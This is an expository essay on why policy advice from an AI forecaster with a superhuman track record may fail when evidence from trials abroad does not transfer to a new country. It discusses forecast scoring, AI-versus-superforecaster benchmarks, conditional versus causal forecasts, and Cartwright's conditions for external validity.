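# When a Superhuman Forecaster's Policy Advice Fails Because Its Evidence Does Not Transfer

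## The argument for following a better forecaster

A superhuman forecaster is a system whose probability forecasts are reliably more accurate than those of the best human forecasters on the same questions. Such a system would be useful to governments, since every policy rests on a guess about its effects. But most evidence about policies comes from another country, another decade, or a few dozen villages that agreed to take part in a study. A system could use all of that evidence, forecast elections and harvests better than any person, and still recommend a programme that fails where a ministry tries it.

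Suppose a health ministry has money for one child nutrition programme. Many of the country's under-fives are stunted (much too short for their age). The ministry's advisers disagree about whether to give mothers cash or add iron to flour. An AI system with a better forecasting record than any of them recommends a different programme, which cut stunting abroad by counselling mothers on feeding and giving food supplements to the thinnest children. Bangladesh faced something like this in the 1990s with a nutrition project modelled on one in southern India.

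The ministry may not lose much by listening to the forecaster. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching four men in a Downing Street room put together a British government position overnight, to be announced in the morning. If the ministry would otherwise make policy this way, an adviser whose track record has been measured looks attractive.

### Forecasts and how to score them

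A forecast here means a probability attached to a question that will have a definite answer by a definite date. "Will the 2028 national survey find fewer than 30% of under-fives stunted?" is such a question, while "Will child nutrition improve?" is too vague. Once the survey is published, someone records the outcome as 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and compares that with the probability.

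The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, today's version is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o the outcome, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives the survey question 80%. If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 either way. Exaggerating worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes 80% can expect 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by reporting it, and 0.20 by reporting 100%.

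Squared probabilities are hard to picture, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, takes the square root of the average score, subtracts it from one and expresses the result as a percentage. Someone who always forecasts 50% then scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) scores 68.9, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*. Someone would get the same score by giving 68.9% to every event that went on to happen and 31.1% to every event that did not. A superhuman system could therefore beat the best people comfortably and still be far from perfect foresight.

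A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is valuable, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten rain forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, which ran from 0 to 2 and gives double today's figures. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored a worse 0.42. That forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated, but no help to a builder deciding which day to pour concrete. Brier pointed out that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% or 100%, provided the forecaster has the skill to justify them.

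### Treatment effects and trials

A forecaster can do well on all such questions without separating causes from coincidences. But the ministry needs to know the programme's treatment effect, which is how much the programme changes an outcome compared with what would have happened without it.

The treatment effect for a single child is the child's height at age two with the programme, minus the height the same child would have reached without it. Nobody can observe both heights. Cartwright (2021), in *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, finds it astounding that researchers can still estimate the average of these differences. They do it with a randomized controlled trial (RCT), which assigns people or places to an intervention by chance. Suppose researchers run the programme in 100 of 200 villages, chosen by lot, and two years later find the two-year-olds there 0.6 cm taller on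 average than those in the other 100. To compare this effect with effects on weight or school marks, they divide it by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of its usual spread. If the SD is 3 cm, the effect is 0.2 SD.

Drawing lots matters because villages differ in many other ways. Had the villages volunteered, those with a good clinic and an energetic headteacher might have come forward first, and their children might have grown taller anyway. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), split the measured difference into two terms:

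difference in average outcomes = average treatment effect + imbalance in all other causes

Random assignment makes the imbalance zero on average over hypothetical repetitions of the lottery, as long as nothing after the draw distorts the comparison. Any one trial usually has some imbalance, though it tends to shrink as the number of villages grows. Random assignment also provides little information beyond the average effect. An average effect of 0.2 SD could mean that every child gained 0.2 SD, or that one child in five gained a full SD and the rest gained nothing.

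A study has internal validity when its conclusion about cause and effect is right for the people and places in the study. It has external validity to the extent that its result holds in other settings. Here the study setting is the 200 villages, and the target setting is the ministry's own country, where it would carry out the policy. The result transfers if the effect holds there too. A study can have good internal validity without external validity. Deaton and Cartwright stress that a trial's estimate applies only to its own sample, often whoever was convenient to enrol, and that extending it to anyone else requires a separate argument.

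They also resist this pair of labels. They think "external validity" leads people to ask whether a trial would produce the same number elsewhere, when the trial can be useful in other ways, such as by helping to explain why a programme works. That is fair, but the ministry does have to predict something about its own children, and Cartwright notes that people who use evidence often want a prediction for one village, one school or one state.

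### What a recommendation contains

The recommendation to adopt the counselling programme has three parts: forecasts of what each option would do, a ranking of those outcomes by value, and a choice. Suppose the system's central forecasts for the first five years look like this.

| Option | Fewer stunted children | Fewer anaemic children | Income of poor households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling and supplements | 40,000 | 10,000 | no change |
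| Cash to mothers | 25,000 | 5,000 | up 8% |
| Iron in flour | 2,000 | 150,000 | no change |

Two people could accept every figure and still disagree about which row is best. Someone who thinks stunting does lifelong damage will probably prefer counselling, and someone who cares most about poverty may want the cash. A forecasting record is no evidence about which of them is right. The essayist Scott Alexander also separates forecasts from value judgments in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, where he says that an AI asked how to vote should describe what the country might look like under each candidate and leave the person to judge which is better.

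Choosing a policy is a further step after accepting the forecasts. Perhaps counselling has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of achieving nothing, while iron in flour is almost certain to work. A cautious minister could accept every forecast, agree that counselling would be better if it worked, and still choose the flour. The minister might also want an option that is not in the table, such as trying counselling in one district first.

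### The four premises

With the parts separated, the case for doing as the system recommends runs as follows.

1. The system has forecast more accurately than the people who would otherwise decide.
2. That accuracy extends to its forecasts of what this policy will do here.
3. The option it ranks first is best by the values of those affected.
4. One should act on the more accurate judgement.

Therefore the ministry should adopt the counselling programme.

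Forecasting scores can settle premise 1, and real systems are close to meeting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* states its finding in its title, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports professionals ahead of AI by a statistically insignificant margin. But premise 1 compares the AI only with "the people who would otherwise decide". Gilbert describes how the Ministry of Justice split the probation service in 2014 and gave most of the lower-risk cases to private companies, without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in benefits, but reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. An AI could have out-forecast the officials behind that reform without forecasting well. It might still have known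 less than the probation officers, whom premise 1 does not mention.

Premise 4 has a philosophical precedent in the "track-record" argument, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. According to this argument, if an authority reliably outperforms you, your best route to the truth is to replace your judgement with the authority's. Deferring only partly, such as by mixing in your own reasons, risks making you less accurate. Lange rejects full deference and lists conditions under which people should hold back from deferring, beginning with "domain mismatch", where a question lies outside the domain in which the system has a proven track record.

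That condition shows that "the more accurate judgement" in premise 4 is ambiguous. It could mean the judgement of whoever has the better overall record, or the judgement more likely to be right about this programme in this country. Premise 4 is close to a truism on the second reading but doubtful on the first, because people with good overall records are often wrong about particular things. Only premise 2 connects the overall record to the ministry's particular question, so the argument depends mostly on that premise.

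A good overall score does little to support the argument for following a better forecaster's policy advice. Suppose a system has answered 10,000 questions, 50 of them about the effects of policies. It averages an excellent Brier score of 0.10 on the other 9,950 but 0.40 on those 50, much worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time. Its overall average is 0.1015, too close to 0.10 for anyone to notice the failure on policy questions.

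Whether real systems have this weakness is an empirical matter. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leaves open how much AI's success on ordinary forecasting questions declines when it is asked what would follow from a decision. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), however, reports small errors in forecasting the results of economic studies.

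Even if the system's accuracy does decay, a defender of deference can reasonably reply that the argument only requires the system to be more accurate than the advisers about the counselling programme. The advisers probably learned much of what they know from the same foreign trials, and if everyone gets worse on policy questions, the system may still be more accurate than they are. To defeat the argument at premise 2, a critic has to show that the system's accuracy falls below what people with local knowledge could achieve. Alternatively, a critic could find a course of action, such as a pilot, that is better than acting on anyone's present judgement.

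Premise 3 is easier to satisfy, at least in principle, because the ministry can ask the affected families what they prefer and then rank the programmes itself. The premise fails if, for example, the system ranks programmes by centimetres of height because trials happen to measure height, when the families would rather have had the money.

### What counts as a misfire

A misfire is a policy that fails or does harm even though the forecaster's past forecasts were honest and accurate. Its forecast for this policy in this place was badly wrong. For example, health workers in the study setting may already have visited every household each week, with the counselling delivered alongside those visits. No published account mentions the visits because everyone there took them for granted, and the target country has none. The forecaster gives the programme an 80% chance of success, but anyone who knew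 about the visits would have put it nearer 20%.

A programme that fails through bad luck can look the same from outside as one that fails because the forecast was wrong. If 80% was the right probability, the programme would still fail one time in five, so a single failure isn't enough to tell whether the forecaster was wrong. Ten outcomes might be enough. If ten programmes each have an 80% chance of success, about eight should succeed, and five or fewer would do so only about 3% of the time. But this calculation assumes the outcomes are independent. If all ten programmes depended on the same missing health workers, they could fail together. Few ministries launch ten comparable programmes in any case.

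The words "had earned its record" exclude another kind of luck, the kind that improves a forecaster's record. According to Astral Codex Ten, luck plays a large part in every forecasting competition, so some winners will have records that overstate their skill. When such a winner's advice turns out badly, the ministry's mistake was to believe premise 1.

A misfire also doesn't involve deceit. A system that reported 80% while expecting the programme to fail would be lying, and the defence against that is to get better at catching lies. That defence doesn't help with a misfire, because an auditor who could inspect everything inside the system would find that 80% was its actual estimate and that it had reasoned soundly from the trials.

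## Forecasting events and forecasting the effects of actions

Premise 1 is that the system forecasts better than the people who would otherwise decide. The best-known evidence for it comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. The institute generates half of them from published data, such as share prices and economic statistics. It takes the other half, the "market questions", from platforms like Polymarket, where people bet on elections, wars and other events.

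In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the leading AI entries and superforecasters. For the top system, built by the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, and researchers usually claim a difference only when the value is below 0.05. A high p-value doesn't prove equality, since a test can miss a small gap. But many of the confidence intervals (the ranges of scores compatible with the data) overlapped substantially, which the institute thought fitted parity better than an AI lead. By October, according to Harford, the best AI systems scored 68.8 on the accuracy index, against 68.9 for the typical superforecaster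 and 62.8 for an ordinary person.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same months. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson reports the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season, where 0 means the teams tied and a negative number means the professionals won.

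| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the professionals and the bots nearly closed within a year. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals still have an edge as individuals, and in the summer four of the ten beat every individual bot.

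### Objections to the parity finding

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. The 2024 group also answered different questions than today's systems do, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable over time.

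The comparison favours the humans in one respect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* noted that the benchmark compares a single AI with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, and in October Harford was still waiting for the new human forecasts.

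Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. For each market question, the institute shows forecasters the price from ten days before the deadline, and a system can score fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the institute's finding that GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

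In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) tested how many of 527 entries had beaten the market. Of these, 442 did clearly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none did clearly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market, with average Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 lower (better) than the market's. The superforecasters had seen prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

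Copying the market price therefore looks like a good explanation for many middling entries but a poor one for the best, since a pure copier could at best tie with the price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that an AI can add information to the price. Its system did slightly worse than market prices on 1,610 difficult questions, but forecasts that combined the two were more accurate than the prices alone.

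Even so, a system that only matches the market may be less accurate than the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that its forecasters beat Polymarket whichever way the undecided Alaska race went, although 16 races are a small sample and Good Judgment has an interest in the result.

No system is clearly superhuman yet, but the ministry's advisers probably aren't superforecasters either. Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found subject specialists barely better than chance at predicting political and economic events. For questions like those on ForecastBench and Metaculus, premise 1 is probably true of today's best systems.

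### Conditional and causal forecasts

Questions in these contests include how many cars Tesla would deliver in early 2026 and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can answer the first one well without knowing how to sell more cars. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the harder problem may now be how to use the forecasts. Decision makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

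The ministry could include its own choice in the question and ask, "If we adopt the programme, will stunting fall?" The question can be read as a request for either a conditional forecast or a causal one. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that people observe an action. A causal forecast is the probability of the outcome if someone chose to bring about the action without changing anything that normally leads to it.

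The two can be far apart. Suppose that some school districts adopt a tutoring scheme. Of the districts that adopt it, 90% are rich, and of those that don't, 10% are. Pupils in rich districts pass their exams 80% of the time and pupils in poor districts 50% of the time, with or without the scheme, so the scheme does nothing. If all districts have the same number of pupils, a perfect conditional forecaster reports:

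pass rate with the scheme = 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%

pass rate without it = 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53%

Both figures are correct. Every year, 77% of pupils in adopting districts pass, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and nothing in its record would look suspicious. But a minister who mistook the 24-point gap for the scheme's effect would pay to extend a useless scheme to every poor district.

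To turn these into causal forecasts, the forecaster should weight rich and poor districts by their share of all districts, whichever group they are in now. If half of all districts are rich, the pass rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% either way, and the effect is zero. In symbols, let *a* be the action, *y* the outcome and *z* the district's wealth:

conditional: P(*y* | *a*) = Σ P(*y* | *a*, *z*) × P(*z* | *a*)

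causal: P(*y* | do(*a*)) = Σ P(*y* | *a*, *z*) × P(*z*)

The sums run over the values of *z*, and "do(*a*)" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for bringing *a* about. The formulas differ only in the last factor. In a randomized trial, wealth has the same distribution in both groups on average, so the formulas agree.

Outside a trial, the causal formula works only if *z* captures whatever influences both adoption and exam results. A forecaster who doesn't know that energetic headteachers influence both cannot include them. Adding every available variable does not solve the problem. If a different scheme worked by raising attendance, comparing districts with equal attendance would hide its effect.

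A system that understands causes well can still produce misleading conditional forecasts. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. The company asked Claude Opus 5 about a US legislative pause on training frontier AI. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion if the pause became law, and 8% if it did not. It had put the chance of the law passing at only 1.5% and reasoned that Congress was unlikely to pass it unless some shock had come first, so the high figure reflected the shock. A legislator who saw only the two percentages might conclude that pauses cause disasters.

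Astral Codex Ten has a similar example about the Democratic presidential nomination. An AI might give Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning the presidency if nominated, and Gavin Newsom 50%, because the party would be more likely to nominate a socialist in an economic crisis that voters blamed on the Republicans. Newsom could still be the stronger candidate with or without a crisis. A party that wants to win should then nominate Newsom, even though both conditional forecasts may be accurate.

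AI systems have also been worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found a significant drop in performance. Experts there told Alexander in November 2026 that they expected gradual improvement and that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

### Conditional markets and Hanson's remedies

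Designers of prediction markets faced the same problem earlier. In a conditional market, traders might bet on what a company's shares will be worth if the board fires the chief executive, and get their money back if the board doesn't. In a second market, they bet on what the shares will be worth if the board keeps the executive. The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed making decisions by comparing the prices in two such markets, and discusses in *Decision Selection Bias* how the comparison can go wrong.

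Here is a simplified version of Hanson's example. The company is equally likely to be in trouble or healthy. If it is in trouble, the shares will be worth $100 if the board fires the executive and $60 otherwise. If it is healthy, they will be worth $110 after a firing and $120 otherwise. The board knows which is true, but the traders don't. Since the board will fire the executive if the company is in trouble and not otherwise, traders price the shares at $100 given a firing and $120 given no firing. These prices make keeping the executive look better. But anyone who knew only what the traders know should prefer a firing, because the shares would be worth $105 on average if the executive were fired and $90 if not.

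Hanson built the original example as a worst case and thinks such reversals are rare. They arise only when the decision draws on information that the prices don't reflect. Hanson proposes either letting the prices decide directly or having insiders trade so that prices include what they know, and in addition making clear when the decision will come. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. Traders would then have a fair basis for estimating what happens without a policy, though estimates of what happens with it could remain biased.

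Letting the forecast decide would only partly help the ministry. The choice would no longer reveal anything new to the forecaster, but a forecaster that had learned about tutoring from districts that chose it for themselves could still report 77% and 53%. Random rejection helps more because, over the years, it creates a group of districts that wanted the scheme and missed it by chance. However, it also means turning down some good policies.

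### Asking an AI for the causal answer

A market has to pay out on something observable, but a user can ask an AI directly for a causal forecast. FutureSearch added a feature for this after Alexander sent the company a draft of the Astral Codex Ten essay. The user lists the options, such as grants of $0, $300,000 or $2 million. The system then takes the perspective of someone in the room with the decision maker and forecasts the outcome of each option, including how other people would react. FutureSearch's *Decision*, the documentation for the feature, says the system should reason about how the choice would cause outcomes, and never from what the choice would reveal about the world.

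FutureSearch says the method relies on four conditions: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision will be made soon, and it is hard to reverse. Grants fit these conditions well, but a national nutrition programme fits them badly because several ministries and a parliament may have a say, and a later government can cancel it. FutureSearch also says it has not fixed its own example about the AI pause.

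The evidence that the feature works is weak. FutureSearch judges from the system's written reasoning that its advice is about as good as a great human forecaster's, and cites the track record of the underlying forecaster. But that record consists of ordinary forecasts, not forecasts of the effects of actions. Plausible reasoning is also weak evidence, since a system can explain how supplements prevent stunting and still be wrong about how many mothers will collect them.

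Another approach is to build a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. Alexander describes asking an AI to forecast every combination of, say, ten yes-or-no variables (2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches) and then comparing branches that differ only in the action. No human would do this, but an AI would need only somewhat more computing. The method amounts to using the causal formula above with a long list of variables in place of *z*, so it has the same weakness that the list can omit an important cause or include a consequence of the action. At least one company is trying something similar, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

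Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody sees the outcome of the option not taken. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to solve this problem with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like, so they can measure both the conditional and the causal answers. Alexander thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions might be similar in the game and in the real world. That seems optimistic for policy questions, because the ministry's difficulty is often a condition that nobody recorded, whereas the game's designers wrote down every rule.

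### Good forecasts from a causally wrong model

Developers who keep choosing whichever system forecasts best may not end up with one that understands causes. In *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* (2000), the econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon argue that when an economy changes abruptly, simple rules with no causal content can forecast better than a model that has the causes roughly right. In that case, a rule's better forecasts are no reason to use it for policy.

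Suppose a summer school raises a district's pass rate from 60% to 65%, and the district runs one every year. In 2027 the exam board introduces a harder exam, which permanently lowers the pass rate by 15 points. One forecaster uses a causal model with the old figures, and another repeats last year's result.

| Year | Actual pass rate | Causal model | Last year's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
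| 2027 | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 2028 | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 2029 | 50% | 65% | 50% |

The simple rule is much more accurate. Now the district asks what would happen in 2030 if it closed the summer school. The rule predicts 50% whatever the district does, and the true answer is 45%. The causal model predicts 60% without the summer school and 65% with it. Both of its levels are wrong, but the 5-point difference is right, and the district needs that difference to decide.

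Hendry and Mizon's suggestion is to combine the two: take the level from the robust rule and the change from the causal model, which here gives 50% − 5 = 45%. A capable AI forecaster could do the same, and nothing in the argument shows that such systems lack causal knowledge. The trouble is that event questions would reward the rule just as much as the combination for as long as the summer school stays open. (In this example the exam board causes the break. The Lucas critique, a separate worry, concerns breaks that the policy itself causes.)

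### Whether a good enough forecaster must understand causes

A defender of premise 2 can cite *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024), which proves that any agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. AI forecasters have stayed accurate through wars, elections and price shocks. Perhaps they could only have done so by learning what causes what, in which case the tutoring scheme would not mislead them.

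The theorem concerns an agent that observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Someone then alters the environment by intervening on variables, for example by fixing one at a set value or by choosing at random among several such changes. The agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best achievable in the altered environment. If regret is zero after every such change, an outsider can work out from the agent's decisions which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for everything that influences the payoff. If regret is small, the outsider can recover an approximate version, with errors that grow roughly in proportion to the regret.

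An agent's bets can reveal its causal model. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a pupil in a rich district will pass an exam. An experimenter imposes tutoring on the district and adds a lottery. With probability *q* the exam goes ahead as usual, and otherwise the pupil fails automatically. If *p* is the pass rate under imposed tutoring, the pupil's chance of passing is *q* × *p*, and the agent should bet on a pass only when that exceeds 0.5. If the experimenter varies *q* and sees the agent switch at 0.625, the agent's estimate of *p* is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, which is a causal forecast inferred from its bets alone. An agent with a wrong estimate would switch at the wrong point and lose money in some of the lotteries.

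The proof relies on strong assumptions. The agent must do well after every change of this kind, including bizarre ones that nobody would make. The best decision must vary with the environment, because if betting on a pass were always best, we could learn nothing from the agent's bets. The agent's decision must also not affect the other variables that determine its payoff. A bet on an exam meets this condition, as most forecasts do, but a ministry's decision to provide tutoring does not. The result holds for "almost all" environments, which leaves out special cases such as two effects that cancel exactly.

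*General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), a follow-up by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, deals with agents whose actions do change the environment. It assumes that the environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and that every state can be reached from every other. If an agent can reliably achieve goals that take many steps, an outsider can use its choices to recover the probability that each action leads to each new state. The longer the goals the agent can handle, the more accurate the recovered model. An agent that pursues only one-step goals need not contain such a model.

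This is closer to what a minister needs, since those probabilities are the effects of actions. But a country's health system is not fully visible, and its rules change. Many AI forecasters run on general models that also carry out long tasks, such as writing software. The theorem may be evidence that those models have learned how actions work on a computer, but it doesn't show that they have learned how feeding programmes work in rural districts.

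Records on event questions don't show that the assumptions of the 2024 theorem hold either. The theorem requires success after interventions on particular variables, while a forecasting record covers only the changes that happened to occur. If only rich districts have ever adopted tutoring, a forecaster who says 77% and 53% has never been tested on a year when poor districts were given it. The theorem does imply that a forecaster with no causal model would do badly under some such change, and following the forecaster's advice could bring about that change for the first time.

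The records also do not measure regret, which compares an agent with the best achievable result. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, who fall well short of perfect foresight. Nobody knows how much of that shortfall is due to unavoidable chance and how much a better forecaster could eliminate, so an AI system could match superforecasters and still have large regret.

A record of outcomes after programmes were introduced or withdrawn at random would be much better evidence. Randomized trials come close to providing one, and AI systems have begun to forecast their results, but a trial tests the programme only in the places that took part.

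## What must hold for a result to carry over

Suppose an AI system has read every published trial of feeding programmes and interpreted them all correctly. It can report what counselling achieved in each place that took part, but the ministry needs to know what counselling will achieve in its own districts, where nobody has tried it.

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates three claims that people make about a policy:

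1. It has worked in at least one place.
2. It works as a rule.
3. It will work in the place that is now considering it.

A good trial can establish the first claim. The ministry wants the third, which people usually reach through the second, often without noticing. Cartwright quotes the economists Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, who wrote that credible evaluations can give governments and donors reliable guidance "beyond national borders". Cartwright's paper is about what must be added to an evaluation before it can provide that guidance.

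### What a trial estimates

Cartwright writes each person's outcome as

*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *W*

For the counselling programme, *Y* could be a child's height at age two. *X* is 1 if the child's village has the programme and 0 if it doesn't. *W* is the combined contribution of causes that act separately from the programme, such as the parents' heights, and *a* is a baseline. The programme adds *b* centimetres to this child's height. All of *a*, *b* and *W* can vary from child to child.

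In the villages with the programme, *X* is 1, so

average height = average *a* + average *b* + average *W*

In the other villages *X* is 0, and the *b* term disappears:

average height = average *a* + average *W*

The researchers subtract the second average from the first. They drew lots for the villages, so the averages of *a*, *b* and *W* should be the same in both groups, apart from chance imbalances. The subtraction therefore cancels *a* and *W* and leaves the average of *b* among the children in the study, which was 0.6 cm in the earlier example of 200 villages.

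The value of *b* depends on the programme's support factors, which are the conditions it needs to have its effect. For example, a mother can act on feeding advice only if the family has food and she has time to cook. Cartwright therefore warns against treating *b* like the strength of gravity, which physicists can measure with balls on a slope and then use for cannonballs. Each combination of support factors gives a different *b*, and the average in the study villages depends on how common each combination was there. The average will be the same in the ministry's country only if the combinations are equally common there, or if a different mix happens to give the same number. Cartwright expects a match to be rare. A larger trial in the study setting, even one of 2,000 villages, would only estimate the same local average more precisely.

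### Cartwright's four requirements

Cartwright lists four things that must hold before a result from one place supports a prediction about another.

One requirement is a shared causal law. The equation above, or at least the fact that *b* isn't zero, has to be true in both settings. Such laws depend on local institutions, habits and technology. Deaton and Cartwright give the exaggerated example of a Rube Goldberg machine in which flying a kite sharpens a pencil. A trial on that machine would correctly find that flying kites sharpens pencils, but the result wouldn't apply anywhere without such a machine. They also borrow Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learns from long experience that the farmer's arrival means food and forecasts perfectly until Christmas morning, when he wrings its neck. They point out that a randomized trial would have led the chicken to the same conclusion. The chicken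 didn't understand the economic arrangement that led the farmer to feed it.

The support factors must also be in place. Deaton and Cartwright give the example of conditional cash transfers, which pay parents for sending their children to school or to a clinic. Parents must want the money and not object too strongly to schooling or vaccination. There must be staffed schools and clinics nearby, and the agency in charge must care about the families. The transfers have worked in many countries because these conditions hold there, so there is sometimes good reason to expect a result to carry over, but the transfers will fail where there are no clinics.

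Checking for support factors is better at ruling policies out than at justifying them, as Weinberger (2014) argues in *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of a book by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie. The transfers will fail in a district with no clinics. But if a district has half as many clinics as the study setting, the effect might fall by half or hardly at all, and a list of support factors isn't enough to predict which.

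Cartwright also requires that the concrete parts of a programme play the same role in both places. For example, a programme of food handouts and talks with mothers works because the handouts give children extra food and the talks inform whoever decides what children eat. In another country, the same handouts or talks may do something else, which is part of Cartwright's explanation for the disappointing results in Bangladesh.

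Finding the right role can be difficult. Suppose mothers in the study setting controlled the food and looked after the children during the day. In the target setting, grandmothers control the food and older sisters look after the children. Should health workers counsel the grandmothers or the sisters? Weinberger objects to Cartwright and Hardie that we cannot answer such questions from the study setting alone, because both descriptions fit the mothers there. Weinberger suggests designing experiments that measure how much of an effect passes through each route.

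A result that meets this requirement can also apply in settings that seem very different from the one studied. Economists have studied vendors at baseball games to learn how people respond to temporary changes in pay. Vendors earn more when crowds are bigger, so expected attendance stands in for the expected wage. If the relation between pay and hours is stable, the finding could apply to workers in other jobs. But Cartwright adds that the vendor study alone cannot establish that the relation is stable.

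Finally, each step in the causal chain must work in the new setting. For example, a mother must hear the advice and cook differently, her child must then eat more, and the extra food must make the child grow. If dirty water gives the child constant diarrhoea, eating more will not make the child grow, even if every earlier step works.

A causal chain can also branch. In Cartwright's hypothetical example, a British policy presses fathers to attend parenting classes. Fathers who attend learn how to help their children, so the children should benefit. In some communities, however, being made to attend may publicly humiliate a father, and he may become violent, perhaps towards the child. Suppose that what fathers learn raises a child's score on some measure of welfare by 3 points, and that humiliation lowers it by 5. The policy then raises the score by 3 points where fathers don't mind the classes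 and lowers it by 2 where attending humiliates them. A trial in either community would give the wrong sign for the other, so a government relying on it could drop good classes or impose harmful ones.

A result carries over only if all four requirements hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is only 41% (0.8⁴), however well the trial was run.

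### Adjusting for a different mix of people

When two places differ only in how common the support factors are, a forecaster can correct for the difference. Suppose counselling cuts malnutrition by 10 percentage points in households where mothers control the food and has no effect in other households. Mothers control the food in 80% of households in the study setting and 25% in the ministry's country.

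effect in the study setting = 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 0 = 8 points

effect in the target setting = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0 = 2.5 points

A minister who expected the published 8 points would get less than a third of that, even though the trial was sound and counselling works equally well in both countries for the same kind of household.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general version, which they call a transport formula. With a prime to mark the target setting, it is

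P′(*y* | do(*a*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*a*), *z*) × P′(*z*)

*a* is the action, *y* is the outcome and *z* is the group a household belongs to. The first factor comes from the trial, which has to report results for each group separately. The second factor comes from an ordinary survey in the target setting, so nobody needs to run the programme there.

The adjustment can change the sign of the effect. Cartwright's *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* describes a treatment that helps one group and harms another equally. If the effects are +4 and −4 and the first group makes up three-quarters of the study, the trial finds an average benefit of 2 points. In a country where the first group is a quarter of the population, the same treatment does an average of 2 points of harm.

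Suppose nobody knows the share of households in which mothers control the food. The effect of counselling is 10 points times that share, so the trial is compatible with any effect from 0 to 10 points. A forecaster with no information about the share can assign probabilities within that range but cannot rule out any part of it, however skilled it is. If it treats every share as equally likely, it will expect an effect of 5 points and give an 80% chance that the effect lies between 1 and 9. It could be perfectly calibrated, provided that shares are spread evenly across the countries it is asked about.

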